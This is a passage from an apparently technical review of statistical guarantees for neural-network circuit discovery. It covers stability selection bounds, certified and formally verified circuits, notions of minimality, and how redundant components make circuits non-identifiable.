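so on average the procedure reports at most about 1.6 irrelevant edges. The table shows how this changes with $q$. An edge must be in 90% of the runs, so the final list can never have more than $q/0.9$ edges. The last row uses the 443 edges that ACDC kept for the indirect object task at its lower threshold.

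| Edges kept in each run | Bound on expected false selections | Longest possible list |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.05 | 38 |
| 160 | 1.0 | 177 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 222 |
| 443 | 7.7 | 492 |

The method works best with many candidates. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, and keeping 26 of them in each run, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, gives a bound of 5.9. To bring the bound below 1, the researcher could keep at most ten heads in each run. But *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises choosing $q$ large enough that the method could select every relevant variable, and ten is too few if the real circuit has 26 heads.

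### Why this is not a false discovery rate

The bound limits the expected number of false edges, while the FDR is the expected share of reported edges that are false. An expected 1.56 false edges would be a small fraction of 160 reported edges but could be most of a list of two. If no edge matters and the procedure always reports one or two edges, 1.5 on average, the bound of 1.56 holds, but every reported edge is false, so the FDR is 100%.

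Dividing 1.6 by the length of the reported list doesn't give the FDR either. Both the number of false selections and the length of the list vary between repetitions of the study, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of averages.

A researcher can still get an FDR guarantee by making the bound on the expected number of false selections very small. The probability of at least one false selection is never more than that expected number, so keeping 35 edges in each run limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. The FDR is never higher than the family-wise error rate. But the final list then has at most 38 edges, even if hundreds matter.

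### What the proof needs from the edges

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, give a short proof that makes clear what each assumption is for. They draw the halves in pairs by randomly splitting the prompts into two sets that don't overlap. Suppose the method keeps an edge in at least 90% of the halves. It then misses the edge in at most 10% of them, so at most 20% of the pairs contain a miss. In the remaining pairs, at least 80% of the total, the method keeps the edge in both halves. For a general threshold $\pi$, that share is at least $2\pi - 1$.

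Let $r_k$ be the probability that the method keeps edge $k$ on a random dataset of half the size. The two halves of a pair contain different, independent prompts, so the probability of keeping the edge in both is $r_k^2$. The expected share of pairs in which this happens is also $r_k^2$, and by Markov's inequality

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{edge } k \text{ is reported}) \le \frac{r_k^2}{2\pi - 1}.$$

If the irrelevant edges are exchangeable, they all have the same $r_k$. If the method is also no worse than guessing, that value is at most the average over all edges, $q/p$. Summing at most $p$ such terms gives Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound. In the example, the method would keep any given irrelevant edge in at most one run in 160, so it would very rarely keep that edge in 90% of runs.

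Exchangeability is very unlikely to hold for edges in a transformer, because they share nodes. If a head's output changes a lot between the original and corrupted prompts, all the edges leaving that head tend to get large scores. Two irrelevant edges from the same head will therefore enter or leave the circuit together more often than two from distant parts of the model. This dependence is harmless by itself, because the proof adds up the edges' separate probabilities and doesn't use their joint distribution.

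The main difficulty is that irrelevant edges have different chances of selection. An edge with an average effect of zero will reach the top 200 more often if its effect is noisy. Many discovery methods also remove edges that don't connect to the rest of the circuit, which favors irrelevant edges next to an important head. Suppose 100 irrelevant edges each have a 50% chance of selection in a run. The proof then allows up to $100 \times 0.25/0.8 \approx 31$ false selections from these edges alone, instead of 1.6 in total. The real number may be much lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

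Selection can be concentrated on a small share of edges. Méloux and colleagues' 330 greater-than circuits together contained only 464 edges, less than 2% of those in GPT-2 small. If some of these 464 edges are irrelevant, they are far more likely to be selected than the average irrelevant edge. The runs varied the settings as well as the data, so they don't measure $r_k$ directly.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability may fail in real data, but report that the bound held up well in their numerical examples. In one example, they looked for edges between 160 genes, with 12,720 possible pairs, and set the bound at 30 false edges. After they shuffled each gene's measurements separately, so that no real edges remained, the procedure selected very few edges or none. But this shuffling also makes the genes independent, which favors the method. An equivalent test for a circuit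 would need a network in which some edges are known to be irrelevant but still share nodes with relevant ones.

### Counting rarely selected edges instead

Shah and Samworth avoid both assumptions by changing what counts as an error. They call an edge a low-probability edge if $r_k \le \theta$ for a chosen $\theta$, and prove that the expected number of such edges in the final list is at most

$$\frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1} \times \big(\text{expected number of low-probability edges kept in a single run}\big).$$

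Shah and Samworth recommend $\theta = q/p$, the average probability of selection. The expected number of edges kept in a single run is at most $q$, so the bound is again $q^2/((2\pi-1)p)$, or about 1.6 in the example. The bound now limits the number of reported edges that the method would keep in at most one run in 160. It holds for any discovery method and any number of pairs, even one, whereas the original theorem strictly covers only the average over every possible half of the data. Shah and Samworth suggest using 50 pairs.

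They also tighten the bound under mild conditions. The bound in the example falls from 1.6 to about 0.54 if, for each low-probability edge, the share of pairs in which the method keeps the edge twice has a single-peaked distribution. A stricter condition on the distribution's shape lowers the bound further. On data from 1,908 genes in colon tissue, allowing half a false selection on average, they selected between four and five genes with this tightest bound, compared with about one with the original.

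Stability selection protects against chance in the choice of prompts but not against a biased score, because the new definition of an error concerns the discovery method and not the model. If a gradient approximation overstates an edge's effect on every prompt, the method will keep that edge in every run, and the edge will count as a correct selection. Heads that come from a faulty ablation like the one Huang examined will also count as correct if the fault is consistent.

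Stability selection also doesn't distinguish between large and trivial effects. With enough prompts, every half gives almost the same ranking, and the procedure reports nearly all of the top 200 edges. The 200th may have a negligible effect, and whether it is reported depends on the researcher's choice of $q$, much as ACDC's circuit depends on its threshold. To claim that each reported edge has an effect of at least a certain size, the researcher still needs a margin null.

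### Applying it to prompts

The proof requires independent observations, so shared templates are a problem here too. The researcher can split by template, putting seven of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates in each half and leaving one out. That would probably shorten the list of edges, because Wu and colleagues found that circuits can differ between templates, but the remaining edges would support a broader claim.

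*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* stresses that the proof depends on subsamples of half the data, and that larger subsamples would need a different bound. Bootstrap samples like those of Méloux and colleagues therefore don't come with this guarantee. Shah and Samworth found that bootstrap samples give similar selection frequencies to half-size subsamples, but most of their proofs don't apply to the bootstrap. Random subsamples also don't show how the list would change under the most damaging small change in the prompts, which calls for a worst-case certificate.

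For methods that average scores over prompts, a hundred runs take little more compute than one, because the researcher scores every edge on every prompt once and then averages the scores over different halves of the prompts. ACDC takes far more compute because its later steps depend on earlier ones, so each half needs a new search. The ACDC pipeline in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, and stability selection would need 100 searches for each circuit reported.

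Some researchers use repeated runs without claiming an error bound. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses bootstrap samples to remove edges with unstable scores before building a circuit, since an edge whose score changes sign across samples may be noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes a majority vote over three extractions, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

The same study shows that a strict threshold can lower a circuit's accuracy. It extracted circuits under five conditions that differed in how common the words in the prompts were. The edges found under all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. The larger set of edges found under most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. If two edges do the same job and the method keeps one of them at random in each run, each will appear in about half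 of the runs. A threshold of 0.9 removes both, even though the behavior needs one of them.

### Varying the threshold instead of the data

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapts stability selection to a different problem, the researcher's choice of how strictly to prune. It starts from an attribution graph, which describes the model's computation on a single prompt. The graph's nodes are mainly features from cross-layer transcoders, sparse networks similar to SAEs that stand in for the model's MLP layers. CIRCUS prunes the graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds. The *stability* of an edge is the share of the resulting circuits that contain it, and the consensus circuit consists of the edges found in all of them.

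If each stricter setting only removes edges from the circuit before it, the edges common to all settings are just those of the strictest circuit. Parekh notes this and, in the main comparison, uses nine combinations that pair strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds or the reverse. The consensus matched one of the individual circuits on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

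The reported size of the consensus depends on the settings. With three nested settings, it had 625 edges, about a fortieth of the edges found under at least one setting. With 25 settings in a five-by-five grid, it had 180 to 265 edges, which carried 72% to 74% of the graph's total edge weight. A full grid includes the combination with both thresholds at their strictest, so this consensus too may be little more than the circuit found at that combination.

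Parekh also tested the consensus by patching. On 20 prompts, copying the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output toward that answer by an average of 19.4 logits. The shift was 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, 1.6 for nodes matched on influence, and 34.2 for all nodes found under any setting. The consensus nodes clearly matter more than the controls, although it is strange that the matched nodes had less effect than the random ones.

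This result probably doesn't show that agreement between settings is useful. The difference between 19.4 and 1.6 is 17.8, the same figure that an appendix gives for the three-setting analysis, where the consensus has the same 625 edges as the nested version. If that is the same experiment, the patching tested only one strict circuit. The two accounts also give different p-values, 0.0004 and 0.0026.

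More direct evidence is the rank correlation between an edge's stability and its approximate effect when ablated, which was only 0.29. With three settings, stability can take only three values for edges that appear at all, and the resulting ties make a high correlation harder to reach. Even so, stability was a poor guide to how much an edge matters in this analysis.

Parekh states that the stability scores carry no formal guarantee, but describes Meinshausen and Bühlmann's original theorem as controlling the FDR under exchangeability. The theorem instead bounds the expected number of false selections. Parekh also says exchangeability fails because the set of thresholds is fixed, but the theorem's exchangeability assumption is about the irrelevant edges. CIRCUS lacks random data because it prunes one graph from one prompt, so an edge cannot be selected in each of two independent halves of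 the data.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem allows a researcher to vary the threshold as well as the data. In each half, $q$ then counts every edge that the method keeps under at least one setting. If the settings ranged as widely as the three in CIRCUS, $q$ would be about 25,000. At $\pi = 0.9$, the graph would need more than 780 million candidate edges for the bound to fall to one false selection.

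## Certificates that a circuit is stable or faithful

Stability selection protects against an unlucky draw of prompts, on average over repetitions of a study. A *certificate* is a worst-case proof that covers every change up to a stated size. Two papers from 2026 offer certificates for circuits, one for changes to the dataset used to find the circuit and the other for changes to the inputs the circuit runs on. Neither guarantees a limit on the share of a circuit's components that are irrelevant.

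### Deleting examples and taking a vote

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, adapt *randomized smoothing*, a technique for making classifiers robust. To classify an image, randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the image can overturn it. Anani and colleagues treat the whole dataset as the input and use random deletions as the noise:

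1. Delete each example independently with probability $p$.
2. Run any discovery method on the remaining examples and record which components it keeps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Certify a component *in* if the method keeps it with probability above a threshold $\tau$, certify it *out* if the method omits it with probability above $\tau$, and otherwise abstain.

Only the components certified in enter the circuit. The certificate's radius is the number of examples that someone may add, remove or replace:

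$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces $r$ examples, and the researcher applies the same random deletions to the old and new datasets. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all $r$ changed examples, so both runs use the same data and return the same circuit. The probability of keeping a component can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. If it starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12$.

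For image models, Anani and colleagues use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.6 = 1.17$, rounded down to a radius of one. If a component's probability is just above 0.95, it stays at or above 0.55 after one example changes, but two changes could lower it to 0.31 and reverse the vote.

Unlike the bounds for stability selection, this argument doesn't require independent examples or exchangeable components. Storing each example's scores keeps the extra compute small, as it does for stability selection. On a ResNet-101 image classifier, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with one second for a single run.

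### What the proof and the confidence level cover

The proof by Anani and colleagues covers only the majority vote, although they state that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" within the radius. A single edit can change the certified circuit even when the radius is one. Suppose the discovery method keeps a channel in every run, and someone adds an image that makes the method drop the channel whenever the image is present. The method now keeps the channel only when the random deletions remove that image, which happens in 60% of runs. The channel still has a majority, but 60% is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure abstains and the channel leaves the circuit.

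The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, because each component's probability is only estimated, from 1,000 runs. The appendix with the proof presents a correction for multiple components as optional, but the algorithm in a later appendix includes a Bonferroni correction over all of them. The 99.9% therefore applies to all the decisions in one circuit together. For ResNet-101, which has 3,840 channels, the procedure certifies a channel as part of the circuit only if the method keeps it in about 98% of the runs, instead of 95%. The correction doesn't cover multiple circuits, so with 100 circuits, one for each image class, the chance of at least one wrong decision could be as high as 10%.

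This confidence accounts only for the randomness of the deletions, because the dataset is fixed. The 0.1% is not the chance that a component is irrelevant or that a new sample of images would give a different circuit.

The largest radii also depend on how the procedure handles runs that contain no prompts. For GPT-2 small's greater-than task, Anani and colleagues use 100 prompts with $p = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which gives a radius of 50. An average run then contains one prompt, and about 37% of runs contain none. If empty runs returned no edges, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, which is too few to certify any edge as included, so the procedure must treat empty runs some other way. If it redraws them, the argument above covers only 29 replaced prompts instead of 50.

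### Smaller and more accurate circuits

Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits from a single run of the same discovery method. For ResNet-101, they used 50 images per class to find a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then set all channels outside the circuit to zero. For GPT-2 small, they used Hanna and colleagues' version of edge attribution patching. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of channels or edges in the circuit.

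| Model and test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |
| GPT-2 small, harder indirect object prompts with distractors | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |

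The ImageNet row uses the same 50 images that were used to find each circuit, so it doesn't measure performance on new images. In every row, Anani and colleagues tried many circuit sizes and report the one with the highest accuracy. For GPT-2 small, they also chose the best of nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ for the certified circuits, an advantage that the ordinary circuits didn't have. The reductions in size are still large on two of the language tasks.

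The gains in accuracy are less general. The figures for ResNet-101 come from ranking channels by a gradient-based relevance score. When Anani and colleagues ranked the channels by average activation, certified circuits reached only 36% accuracy on ImageNet-A. On a vision transformer, the accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

### When a circuit outperforms its model

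ResNet-101 correctly classifies 7% of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the smaller ResNet-50 misclassifies. ResNet-101's certified circuits correctly classify 94%, so they must disagree with the full model on at least 87% of the images. If faithfulness means reproducing what the full model does, these circuits are very unfaithful.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports the same problem on a smaller scale. One circuit in a small language model had a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would mean that it matched the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a separate measure for each possible goal. One rewards good performance on the task, and the other measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, with zero as the best score. A circuit that turns 7% into 94% would score very well on the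 first measure and badly on the second.

Such a circuit can still be informative, since it may show that ResNet-101 contains channels that respond correctly to an unusual crocodile but that other channels override them. Hanna and colleagues point out that an explanation is incomplete if it omits components that inhibit performance. To explain why ResNet-101 misses the crocodile, a researcher would need the channels that the certified circuit leaves out.

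The 94% may also have a less interesting explanation. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class, so the African crocodile circuit would score 100% even if it gave that label to every image. Removing channels could bring a circuit close to labeling every image with its own class by removing the evidence for competing classes. Anani and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of larger circuits partly to "competing or spurious features".

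The results on ImageNet-O add to this suspicion. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the dataset as images of objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 still labeled confidently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that a good classifier should have low confidence on these images. No ImageNet label is correct for them, so "accuracy" probably means agreement with the wrong label that ResNet-50 chose. If so, the circuits' average accuracy of 98% would mean that they nearly always predict their own class for images that contain no object of that class.

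This doesn't prove that the circuits ignore their input, since the full ResNet-101 matches those labels 81% of the time. In the circuit for digital watches, the channels certified as part of the circuit respond to watch faces, while many of the channels on which the procedure abstained respond to hands and wrists. But such pictures don't show how often the circuit labels a photograph of something else as a watch. Running every circuit on images from the other 99 classes would measure this kind of error. The indirect object results don't have this weakness, because the right name changes from prompt to prompt.

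### Proving faithfulness for every input in a region

A circuit's agreement with the model on a list of examples is limited evidence that the circuit is faithful. Wu and colleagues note that a circuit could compute a very different function and match the model only at the tested input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan rule this out within small regions by using neural network verification, which proves properties of a network for infinitely many inputs at once.

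Let $f_G(z)$ be the full model's logit for the correct class on image $z$, and $f_C(z)$ the circuit's logit when all other components are zero. Around a given image $x$, they prove that

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The condition on $z$ means that no pixel in $z$ differs from the same pixel in $x$ by more than $\epsilon$. To prove the bound, they join the model and the circuit into one network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier then computes limits on the values in each layer that hold for every image in the region. If these limits are too loose to show whether the bound holds, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

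The search starts with the full model and works backward from the last layer, as ACDC does. It removes a component if the verifier can prove that the circuit stays within $\delta$ of the full model after the removal. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked the bound only on each circuit's three original images. The table shows the average circuit sizes for both searches and the share of circuits from the comparison search that met the bound throughout the region.

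| Task | Components in the model | Size of ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that meet the bound | Size of proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

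Adding a few components was usually enough to turn a circuit that failed somewhere in the region into one that provably never did. The number needed rises quickly with the size of the region. When Hadad and colleagues allowed the pixels of the digits to vary five times as much, none of the ordinary circuits met the bound, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so large a share of the network that they explain little.

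The main classification experiments limit only how far the circuit's logit for the correct class can differ from the model's, with a tolerance of 2 for digits. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a logit of 8 and the runner-up 5. A circuit that gives them 6.5 and 7 meets this limit but chooses the wrong digit. Hadad and colleagues also tested a stricter criterion on the digits, which requires the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up. Of the ordinary circuits found with that criterion, 73% met it throughout the region.

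Hadad and colleagues offer a similar proof for the replacement values. They let the components outside the circuit take any values that arise on images in a region around $x$, rather than setting them to zero, and prove that the circuit's output stays within $\delta$. The result therefore doesn't depend on one arbitrary replacement value. But if the region is small, the replacement values come from images almost identical to $x$, so the components outside the circuit still carry most of their information about it. In one run that combined both kinds of proof, even a circuit with no components passed. They excluded that case from their results.

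### Four meanings of "minimal"

A faithful circuit may contain useless components, so Hadad and colleagues also prove that their circuits are minimal, in four senses of increasing strength. They illustrate these senses with a model of six components and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ are 1 when the inputs differ, and $v_6$ is always 0. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output always equals $x_2$.

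| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal example shows why testing components one at a time can mislead. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves it unchanged, because their only role in the circuit is to cancel each other.

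Repeating the backward search until it can remove no more components gives a locally minimal circuit. A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never does this when a circuit must pass both kinds of proof, the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from two images could also arise from one image. The last condition is hard to meet because a single image determines all the activations together.

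The search for the smallest faithful circuit starts by finding groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. Under the same condition on adding components, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such group. The size of the smallest set that does so is therefore a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and if that set is itself faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists. Even for the 34-neuron digit network, checking groups of up to three neurons took thousands of calls to the verifier for each image.

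### How far verification reaches

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based methods still operate on small models and certify behavior without identifying a unique true circuit. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified how accurately SAEs reproduce GPT-2's activations, but only one layer at a time. They had to estimate the range of activations at each layer from sampled inputs, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

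*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses direct proofs for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. To reach the scale of GPT-2 small, Somani changed the model by removing the normalization layers, replacing attention heads with short programs and retraining a few of the remaining parameters. The resulting three-edge circuit chooses the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Somani stresses that the proof applies to this rebuilt model and those prompts. On a similar task with brackets, no circuit was exact until it included all 144 heads.

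For an unmodified language model, the practical alternative to a proof is a statistical guarantee about average faithfulness. Asiaee computed intervals for the average faithfulness of indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small. The intervals confirmed high faithfulness in some cases but did not support some apparent differences between discovery methods. A circuit with high average faithfulness can still fail on rare prompts, whereas a proof over a region would rule out failures within it.

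### Four guarantees compared

| Guarantee | What it limits | Where it holds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low FDR | The expected share of reported components whose null hypotheses are true | On average over repetitions of the study | Valid p-values, e-values or knockoffs, and for some procedures a condition on dependence |
| Few expected false selections | The expected number of reported components that the method would rarely select | On average over repetitions of the study | Independent prompts |
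| Invariance to data edits | Changes in the majority vote on each certified component | For every dataset within the radius | Many reruns of the discovery method |
| Provable faithfulness | The difference between the circuit's output and the model's | For every input in a region | A network small enough to verify |

A certified component can be irrelevant to the model's output. Suppose a researcher ranks a ResNet's channels by average activation, one of the three scores that Anani and colleagues tested. One channel responds strongly to every photograph, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it would not change any logit. The channel ranks near the top on any subset of the images, so the method keeps it in every run and the procedure certifies it as part of the circuit. Replacing images doesn't help, because the channel responds to the new ones too. Ladner and Althoff describe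 a similar case, in which large constant terms make an SAE's features active on every input, so the list of active features is perfectly stable but unrelated to what the model does.

Stability selection with Shah and Samworth's definition doesn't count this channel as an error, because the method always selects it. A proof of faithfulness doesn't exclude it, since a useless channel doesn't harm a circuit's output, but a proof of local minimality would. Only the FDR counts it as a false discovery, if the null hypothesis concerns the effect of removing the channel.

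A low FDR doesn't imply faithfulness, however. A researcher might report 20 heads of GPT-2 small that all have a real effect on the indirect object task, so that the list contains no false discoveries, and still find that together they reproduce only a tenth of the logit difference.

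## Redundant components and circuits that are equally good

Counting false discoveries requires a yes-or-no answer to whether each component matters. When two components do the same job, that answer can depend on the test.

### A network that computes "A or B"

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network's input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

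Setting only A or only B to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other component still carries the input. Setting both to 0 fixes the output at 0, which is wrong whenever the input is 1. Each component is also sufficient alone, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the full network's output on both inputs.

| Method | Result | Components reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component at a time | Both effects are exactly zero | None |
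| Test whether a component adds information to the other | Neither does | None |
| Test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient | {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass | Whichever circuit the researcher proposed |
| Remove components in sequence, trying A first | A can go, and then B can't | B |
| Remove components in sequence, trying B first | B can go, and then A can't | A |
| Set one component to 1 when the input is 0 | The output changes to 1 | A and B |

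Suppose components A and B are redundant and a search returns only B. If we test the null hypothesis that ablating B alone has no effect, the null is true, so the list has a false discovery proportion (FDP) of 100% even though B reproduces the network perfectly. If we instead test the null that setting B to 1 has no effect, the null is false and the list contains no false discoveries, but it omits A, for which the same null is also false. Ablating one component at a time returns an empty list, which has an FDP of 0 but explains none of the network's behavior.

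ACDC removes edges in sequence, so it would keep only one of the two components. Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which ACDC tries a component's inputs as a setting, and the order affected the result in one of their experiments. Repeating the search on new data wouldn't reveal the problem, because with a fixed order every run would return the same component. Stability selection would then give that component a perfect score and never select the other.

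Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because {A} and {B} are the same size and swapping A with B leaves the network unchanged. More data doesn't help either, since all three circuits already match the network on every possible input. Another kind of intervention does help. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} excludes A and predicts 0. Only {A, B} predicts the network's response to every such intervention. Requiring a circuit to predict more interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly. In this example, the researcher already knows which interventions to try, but in a large network, two components may be redundant on some prompts and not on others.

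For activation patching, the remedy for redundancy is to patch in both directions. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into a normal run, and *denoising* puts a normal activation into a corrupted run. If a network computes "A or B", and both A and B are 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run, noising A has no effect, but denoising A restores the output to 1. If the network computes "A and B" instead, noising A changes the output to 0, but denoising A has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes combining the two, because standard discovery methods often find only part of an "or" and can return different circuits on different runs.

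### Compensation after ablation

Real language models also compensate for missing parts. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

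They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

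The difference arose because, after an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 1.0 to the logit would have a total effect of about 0.3, and a test with a margin of 0.5 would not report it.

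That wouldn't be a statistical error, because the total effect really is below the margin. But McGrath and colleagues ask which is responsible for the answer, the layer that produces it in the intact model or the parts that would produce it if that layer were missing. FDR control can't settle this, because the researcher has to decide it before writing down the null hypothesis.

A network can partly compensate for an ablation even without a backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later head or MLP could respond. The final normalization step still made up for some of the loss because its scale changed, which amplified what remained in the residual stream. A researcher who attributed all the recovery to backup heads would therefore search for some heads that don't exist.

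*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes backup behavior from *overdetermination*, which is the situation in the "A or B" network. A backup component takes over only when the main one is missing. Ablating components one at a time finds the main component, and the researcher can find the backup by leaving the main one ablated and searching again. In overdetermination, both components are active at once and each is sufficient for the behavior, so the first search finds neither.

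The "A or B" network may be an extreme case. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that push the output in the same direction usually add to each other's effects, so ablating any one of them changes the output somewhat. Even when other components compensate for 70% of an ablation's effect, 30% remains for a test to detect. But Mueller warns against treating a few missed components as harmless, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will miss those kinds systematically.

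### Counting every circuit in a small network

In very small networks, researchers can test every possible circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested every circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It found 85 circuits that performed this task perfectly. For each circuit, it found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or".

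They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, so causal tests didn't single out one explanation either.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, presumably because it left less spare capacity.

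These counts overstate how many different mechanisms a network has. A circuit counts as perfect even if it contains unnecessary neurons, so many of the 85 may be larger versions of others. By the same standard, the "A or B" network has three perfect circuits. But Méloux and colleagues report that keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

It is less clear how far the result extends to larger models. The same search found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that part had only three neurons in each hidden layer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

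They also discuss whether multiple explanations are a problem. Two formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. If a circuit only has to help someone predict or control a model, several circuits may do equally well. But an error rate for a list of components requires a fact about which components belong on the list.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

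*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places this problem among four ways in which an explanation can fail.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices in the analysis | New prompts change which edges rank in the top 200 |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A researcher wants a small circuit, but the behavior needs nearly every head |
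| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity isn't the one in the claim | A probe finds sentiment in activations, and a researcher claims that the model uses it |

Multiple-testing corrections address only part of the first failure, estimation error, which also includes variation between random seeds, datasets and analysis settings. Repeated runs and confidence intervals can reveal much of that variation. Comparisons with random networks help with the fourth failure, as they did for the probe that predicted sentiment from an untrained BERT.

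Neither remedy resolves non-identifiability. The "A or B" network has only two possible inputs, so a researcher can test it on both and eliminate sampling error, but the three circuits are still equally good.

The paper attributes non-identifiability to two problems that need different remedies. For probes and SAEs, the main problem is *underspecification*, meaning that the data don't narrow the choice of explanation enough, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. For ablation and circuit discovery, the main problem is *overdetermination*, which calls for more varied interventions.

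### Different edges, possibly the same mechanism

Finding many circuits in a model doesn't show that it has many mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model must predict the target. Four conditions each draw their words from a different frequency band, based on how common the words are in the training data, so word frequency varies while the task stays the same. A fifth condition mixes the bands.

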